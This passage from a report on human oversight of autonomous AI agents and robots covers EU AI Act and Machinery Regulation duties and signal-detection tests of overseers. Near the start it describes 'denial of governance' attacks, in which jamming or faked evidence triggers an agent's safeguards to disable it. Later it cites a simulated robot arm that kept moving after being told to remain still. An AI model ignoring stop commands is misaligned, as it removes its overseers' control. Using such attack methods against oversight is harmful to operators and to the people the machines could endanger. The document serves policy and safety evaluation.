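An opponent who can't take over a drone may still be able to disable it by triggering its commander's safeguards. Sahoo calls this denial of governance and describes three methods: feeding in strange data to lower a component, faking evidence that a sensor is compromised so that the agent discards correct information, and imitating faulty drones so that the swarm expels working ones. Using the minimum of the components as the score makes the first method easier, since lowering any one of them is enough. Jamming may be the simplest way to lower one. It stops the operator from confirming the agent's state, so in the 30-minute example, 12 minutes of jamming would restrict the agent and 24 would take it out of the mission.

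Sahoo suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them at random within approved limits. This makes an attack harder to plan, but operators also find it harder to predict when their own agents will stop. Hiding the threshold also doesn't help against an attacker who can keep jamming, because that attacker doesn't need to know it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack on AI agents in general and recommends distinguishing confirmed from ambiguous evidence. A failed cryptographic check may justify restricting an agent at once, whereas odd behaviour may call for corroboration. The paper also suggests hysteresis, making authority harder to regain than to keep. For example, an agent that loses authority at 0.6 might regain it only at 0.7. This stops the agent from switching back and forth between levels, but also prolongs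 the effect of a successful attack.

### Grading the evidence instead

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the July 2026 survey, proposes six levels for grading how well the evidence supports a particular use of a robot or other machine with a body.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim yet, however impressive the demonstrations |
| T1 | Largely predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision |
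| T2 | Selected skills, with a person ready to step in |
| T3 | A complete task under specified conditions, with a timely request for help if they no longer hold |
| T4 | Several tasks, including recovery from foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | Continued trust as tasks, models and conditions change, through repeated review |

Assessors consider capability, safety, system design, evidence and governance. As in Sahoo's score, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, because the least supported safety-critical area limits the level. A level applies to one machine doing one kind of task in a specified setting, so the same robot could be at T3 in a warehouse and T0 in a hospital. The level can also go down, for instance after an unresolved incident.

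The levels and the score measure different things. A T4 robot depends less on people than a T1 robot, so a higher level doesn't mean more human control. A robot's level also changes through reviews, whereas Sahoo's score is supposed to change during a mission. A commander could use the levels to decide whether to deploy a machine and something like the score to decide whether to let it continue.

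The survey sets no numerical thresholds for the levels and leaves them to standards for each field. This avoids the false precision of a score such as 0.67, but two assessors could give the same robot different levels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, rate the survey as only partly successful at turning governance into practice. They give their own paper full marks in all four categories, so the rating isn't independent.

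### What a test would involve

Nobody appears to have published a test of the Control Quality Score with real operators or machines. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices in August 2026. They left out whether people can supervise military AI agents, because answering that requires studies with human participants. They consider it an open question how to measure effective oversight of changing systems with many agents.

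Sahoo suggests calibrating the components with existing benchmarks for AI agents. These could help rate the agent, but they can't show how a tired operator would use the dashboard. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) illustrates what is needed. In this study of partly automated driving, researchers chose behavioural measures they expected to relate to drivers' sense of control, then used data from drivers to check whether they did. Drivers who shared control with the car gave higher ratings for having sufficient control and understanding the vehicle. Feeling in control isn't the same as being in control, but the researchers did compare their measures with something outside their own formulas.

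Testers could check the Control Quality Score against failures planted in simulated missions. They could make a drone ignore corrections, give it false data or cut its link, and record whether the score fell while the operator could still prevent harm. They should also run missions without failures, to count unnecessary restrictions, and missions without the dashboard, to see whether it helps operators. Even if the score fell in time for all 60 of 60 planted failures, the true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 6%, by the same bound that *R-BED* uses.

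## The EU's legal duty of effective oversight and how it could be tested

Using the Control Quality Score is voluntary, but the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires effective human oversight of some systems. These are systems it classes as high-risk because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For robots, the EU is moving this requirement into its machinery law. Neither law specifies how effective the oversight has to be.

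### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the AI Act's provision on oversight as of July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2).

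Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A human supervisor therefore supplements these safeguards.

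Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last column of the table suggests what a test on a robot could measure for each item.

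| Item | What overseers must be able to do | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Share of staged faults they notice |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Share of wrong outputs they accept |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Share of warnings they explain correctly |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether the robot's behaviour changes as they intended |
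| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Time until the robot and the people near it are safe |

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face on a street camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border control. That "two" is the only number in Article 14, which sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum time for stopping a machine.

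Paragraph 4 also concerns what overseers are able to do, which can differ from what they do. A provider might try to satisfy item (b) by including a page about automation bias in the manual, but an overseer who has read that page may still accept wrong outputs.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and employers must inform workers before using such a system at work.

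This division of duties can leave a gap. Suppose a provider tests its system with one overseer for every four machines, and a deployer assigns one overseer to twelve. The deployer has broken the instructions if they set a limit of four machines per overseer. But if they only call for adequate staffing, the deployer may organize its staff as it likes, and neither company has to show that one person can oversee twelve machines.

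### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to robots from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The new regulation excludes weapons, aircraft and most road vehicles, so it covers warehouse robots but not Patriot batteries or driverless taxis.

The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which moves and works in its area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The information must show completely and accurately what the machine is doing and where it is, and must include alerts about dangerous situations that require the supervisor to intervene. The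 machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

These rules leave fast reactions to the machine, as the time condition requires. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. It must also work inside a protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. But the supervisor may not be paying attention even when the supervisory function is active. The regulation defines this surveillance as "non permanent" and sets no response time.

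Under one clause, the robot may accept remote orders only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices are working. This is sensible for a remote start, but read literally, the clause also covers stopping. A supervisor whose camera had failed couldn't stop the robot remotely and would have to rely on the robot's own safety functions.

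Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which changes as they learn, have to meet further requirements:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machines must tell operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why.

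The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover dangers that could foreseeably develop as the machine learns. If "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in assessing it before sale. A language model that only plans a robot's tasks, while a conventional scanner protects people, would probably not need this assessment. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so people could dispute whether the term covers a robot whose model stops learning before sale.

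Several requirements for all machines address failures that researchers have seen in robots. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone gives the stop command, and the machine must not drop what it is holding. The simulated arm that kept moving after the instruction "remain still" would fail the first requirement if that instruction counts as a stop command. Manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload, whereas California's monthly reports on test cars can omit the version.

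The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which was the main task of Uber's test driver in Tempe. But if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet the objective of any of these requirements, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

### Which law governs a robot

Until July 2026, the AI Act was due to apply in full to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. To reduce overlaps, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not among them. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant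 ones in the AI Act, including those on oversight.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, which moves machinery to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for the high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for high-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices; deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

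A warehouse robot sold in 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation, but it may not have to meet any equivalent of Article 14. A surgical robot is a medical device, so if its AI is high-risk, Article 14 itself will apply from August 2028.

The new machinery requirements may also leave out the deployer's duties. The Omnibus requires them to reflect the AI Act's design requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. A company that uses an AI-controlled robot may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign trained overseers with authority to intervene, unless the system is high-risk for another reason. Workplace safety law could fill part of this gap.

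Manufacturers also lack technical detail because the harmonized standards are delayed. When a product follows a harmonized European standard, authorities assume it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Union cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In May 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that, until harmonized standards appear, manufacturers must base risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology. The Omnibus lets machine makers use standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own standards.

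The standards are the most likely place for a numerical pass mark. The two laws specify how long companies must keep records, but not how many dangerous actions an overseer must catch or how quickly. Leaving such numbers out of a general law makes sense, because a detection rate that is too low for a robot pouring molten metal may be needlessly high for one that sorts parcels. But if the standards omit them too, each company can decide for itself what "effective" means.

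### Handover, error detection and synergy

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, as drivers do in a Level 3 car. In error detection, the person has to notice the AI's error and decide whether to override it. Synergy means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

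A handover test can begin timing at an alert, but an error detection test has to include errors that cause no alert. A test for synergy also requires knowing how the AI and the person each perform alone. Suppose a robot working alone takes 10 dangerous actions per shift, a person operating it remotely takes 4, and the robot with that person as overseer takes 6. Oversight has made the robot safer, but it would be safer still if the person operated it. Synergy would mean that the two together did better than either alone, for example by taking only 2 dangerous actions.

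Article 14 doesn't mention these categories. Its items on noticing anomalies and disregarding outputs suggest that being able to respond to an alarm isn't enough, so error detection is probably the minimum. The article doesn't require synergy.

### Turning error detection into a test

The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must distinguish signs of danger from everything else. Suppose 10 of a robot's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and an overseer catches 80% of these in time but wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones.

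| | Overseer stops the robot | Overseer lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous actions | 8 | 2 |
| 990 safe actions | About 50 | About 940 |

The overseer prevents 8 dangerous actions, misses 2 and interrupts about 50 safe ones, so only about one stop in seven is justified. The 80% detection rate is not very informative without the number of needless stops, because someone who stopped every action would prevent every dangerous one.

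Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell dangerous actions from safe ones and how readily they stop the robot. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of dangerous actions stopped) − z(share of safe actions stopped),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For this overseer, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. If that ability stays the same and only the readiness to stop changes, the standard model with two equally wide normal distributions gives the following results.

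| Readiness to stop | Safe actions stopped | Dangerous actions stopped | Needless stops | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 56% | 10 | 4.4 |
| Medium (the example) | 5% | 80% | 50 | 2 |
| High | 20% | 95% | 198 | 0.5 |

A clearer display might raise d′ and improve both rates, whereas telling the overseer to be more careful may only make them stop the robot more often.

Oversight helps only if it prevents more harm than its needless stops cause. Leaving aside the overseer's wages, the medium setting is worthwhile if one dangerous action does more harm than about six needless stops. Moving from medium to high prevents 1.5 more dangerous actions but adds nearly 150 needless stops, so it is justified only if one dangerous action does at least as much harm as 99 needless stops. This could easily be true of a robot arm that might crush someone and can pause harmlessly. It is less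 likely for a walking robot, which may fall when someone stops it. At the medium setting, oversight would do more harm than good if more than one needless stop in six caused an accident as serious as the ones the overseer prevents.

A correct decision to stop counts only if the robot reaches a safe state before the harm occurs. If the overseer recognizes 8 of 10 dangerous actions but responds too late to 4 of those 8, the detection rate is 80% but the prevention rate is 40%.

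Oversight is harder to do and to test when errors are rare. If only one action in every 1,000 is dangerous, the same overseer interrupts about 50 safe ones, and only one stop in 63 is justified. People who are wrong that often may become reluctant to stop the robot, and will then miss more dangerous actions.

The test also needs many dangerous actions. If an overseer catches 8 out of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows this to between 71% and 87%. But if only one action in 100 is dangerous, testers need 10,000 actions to get 100 dangerous ones, which means about 28 hours of watching if the robot acts every 10 seconds. Testers can save time by planting more dangerous actions, as long as overseers don't come to expect them.

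### Evidence from people who oversee AI

In the simulated flight task of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out. At that rate, the overseer in the example would catch about six dangerous actions instead of eight. The aid wasn't a modern AI system, so the figure is only a rough guide for robots.

Workload affects how people check as well as how much they catch. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people oversaw a language model that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or to focus on borderline cases.

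The workshops examined what overseers need and weren't designed to measure detection rates. Overseers of a moving robot are even less able to check everything, because the robot keeps acting while they check. Checking selectively saves effort, but it tends to find errors only where the overseer expects them.

Faas and colleagues use Sterz and colleagues' theory that overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own behaviour and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 mostly covers means and knowledge. Self-control and motivation depend more on working conditions, such as the length of shifts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

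The framework also cites research in which explanations and transparency didn't guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. They can still help in some cases. In *Mirror Eyes*, for example, people objected to one mistake slightly sooner when the robot's eyes were more informative. A long written explanation could delay an objection, because the robot keeps moving while the overseer reads.

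### False assurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies require. The policies then give false assurance, because a government can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green proposes that institutions first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and then submit the justification to democratic review.

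Ineffective oversight can also shift blame to an operator who barely controlled the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, though the operator protects the technology and its makers. According to Hawley, something similar nearly happened to the tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown.

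The European duty could have the same effect. After an accident, a provider that has supplied a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias can claim that the overseer should have intervened. The overseer may have a defence under Article 14, which requires the provider to make effective oversight possible. But without a measure of effectiveness, the two sides can only argue about whether the provider met that requirement after someone has been hurt.

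The best reply to these criticisms is to test the person and the machine together before deployment. If trained overseers with a normal workload catch only 40% of dangerous actions, the provider knows the arrangement doesn't work and can't fairly blame the next person who misses one. The test may also confirm Green's suspicion that nobody can do the job, in which case the provider has to build the protection into the machine or not sell it for that use. But if most overseers catch 95% of dangerous actions, a company may treat every miss as personal negligence, even though overseers this good still miss one in 20.

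### Testing the person and machine together

Zhu and Cai view a test result as a property of the whole configuration, meaning the model, the software around it, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the interface can alter the result even if the model stays the same. They recommend five outcomes for evaluating oversight, which a robot trial could measure as follows.

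| Outcome | Measure in a robot trial |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted dangers noticed, and share of safe actions stopped |
| Quality of intervention | Share of interventions that suit the situation, such as lowering a load before cutting the power |
| Time | Seconds from the first sign of danger to a safe state, compared with the time to harm |
| Cognitive load | How results change in the last hour of a shift or with more robots per overseer |
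| Recovery | Whether everyone is still safe several minutes later and work can resume without a new danger |

Testers should run the same tasks with and without an overseer to measure what the overseer contributes. They should also report each overseer's results separately, because an average detection rate of 80% could mean that everyone catches 80%, or that half catch 95% and the other half 65%. The results would apply only to the tested number of robots per overseer, so a deployer that wanted to triple that number would need a new trial.

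A harmonized standard could then set pass marks according to risk, as factory standards already do for the reliability of safety functions. By the calculation used for drivers, overseers would have to stop 29 out of 29 planted dangers in time to show a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 out of 299 to show at least 99%. For hazards that could kill someone, even one miss in 100 may be too many. Installing a protective device that works without the overseer will often be cheaper than proving that the overseer is reliable enough.
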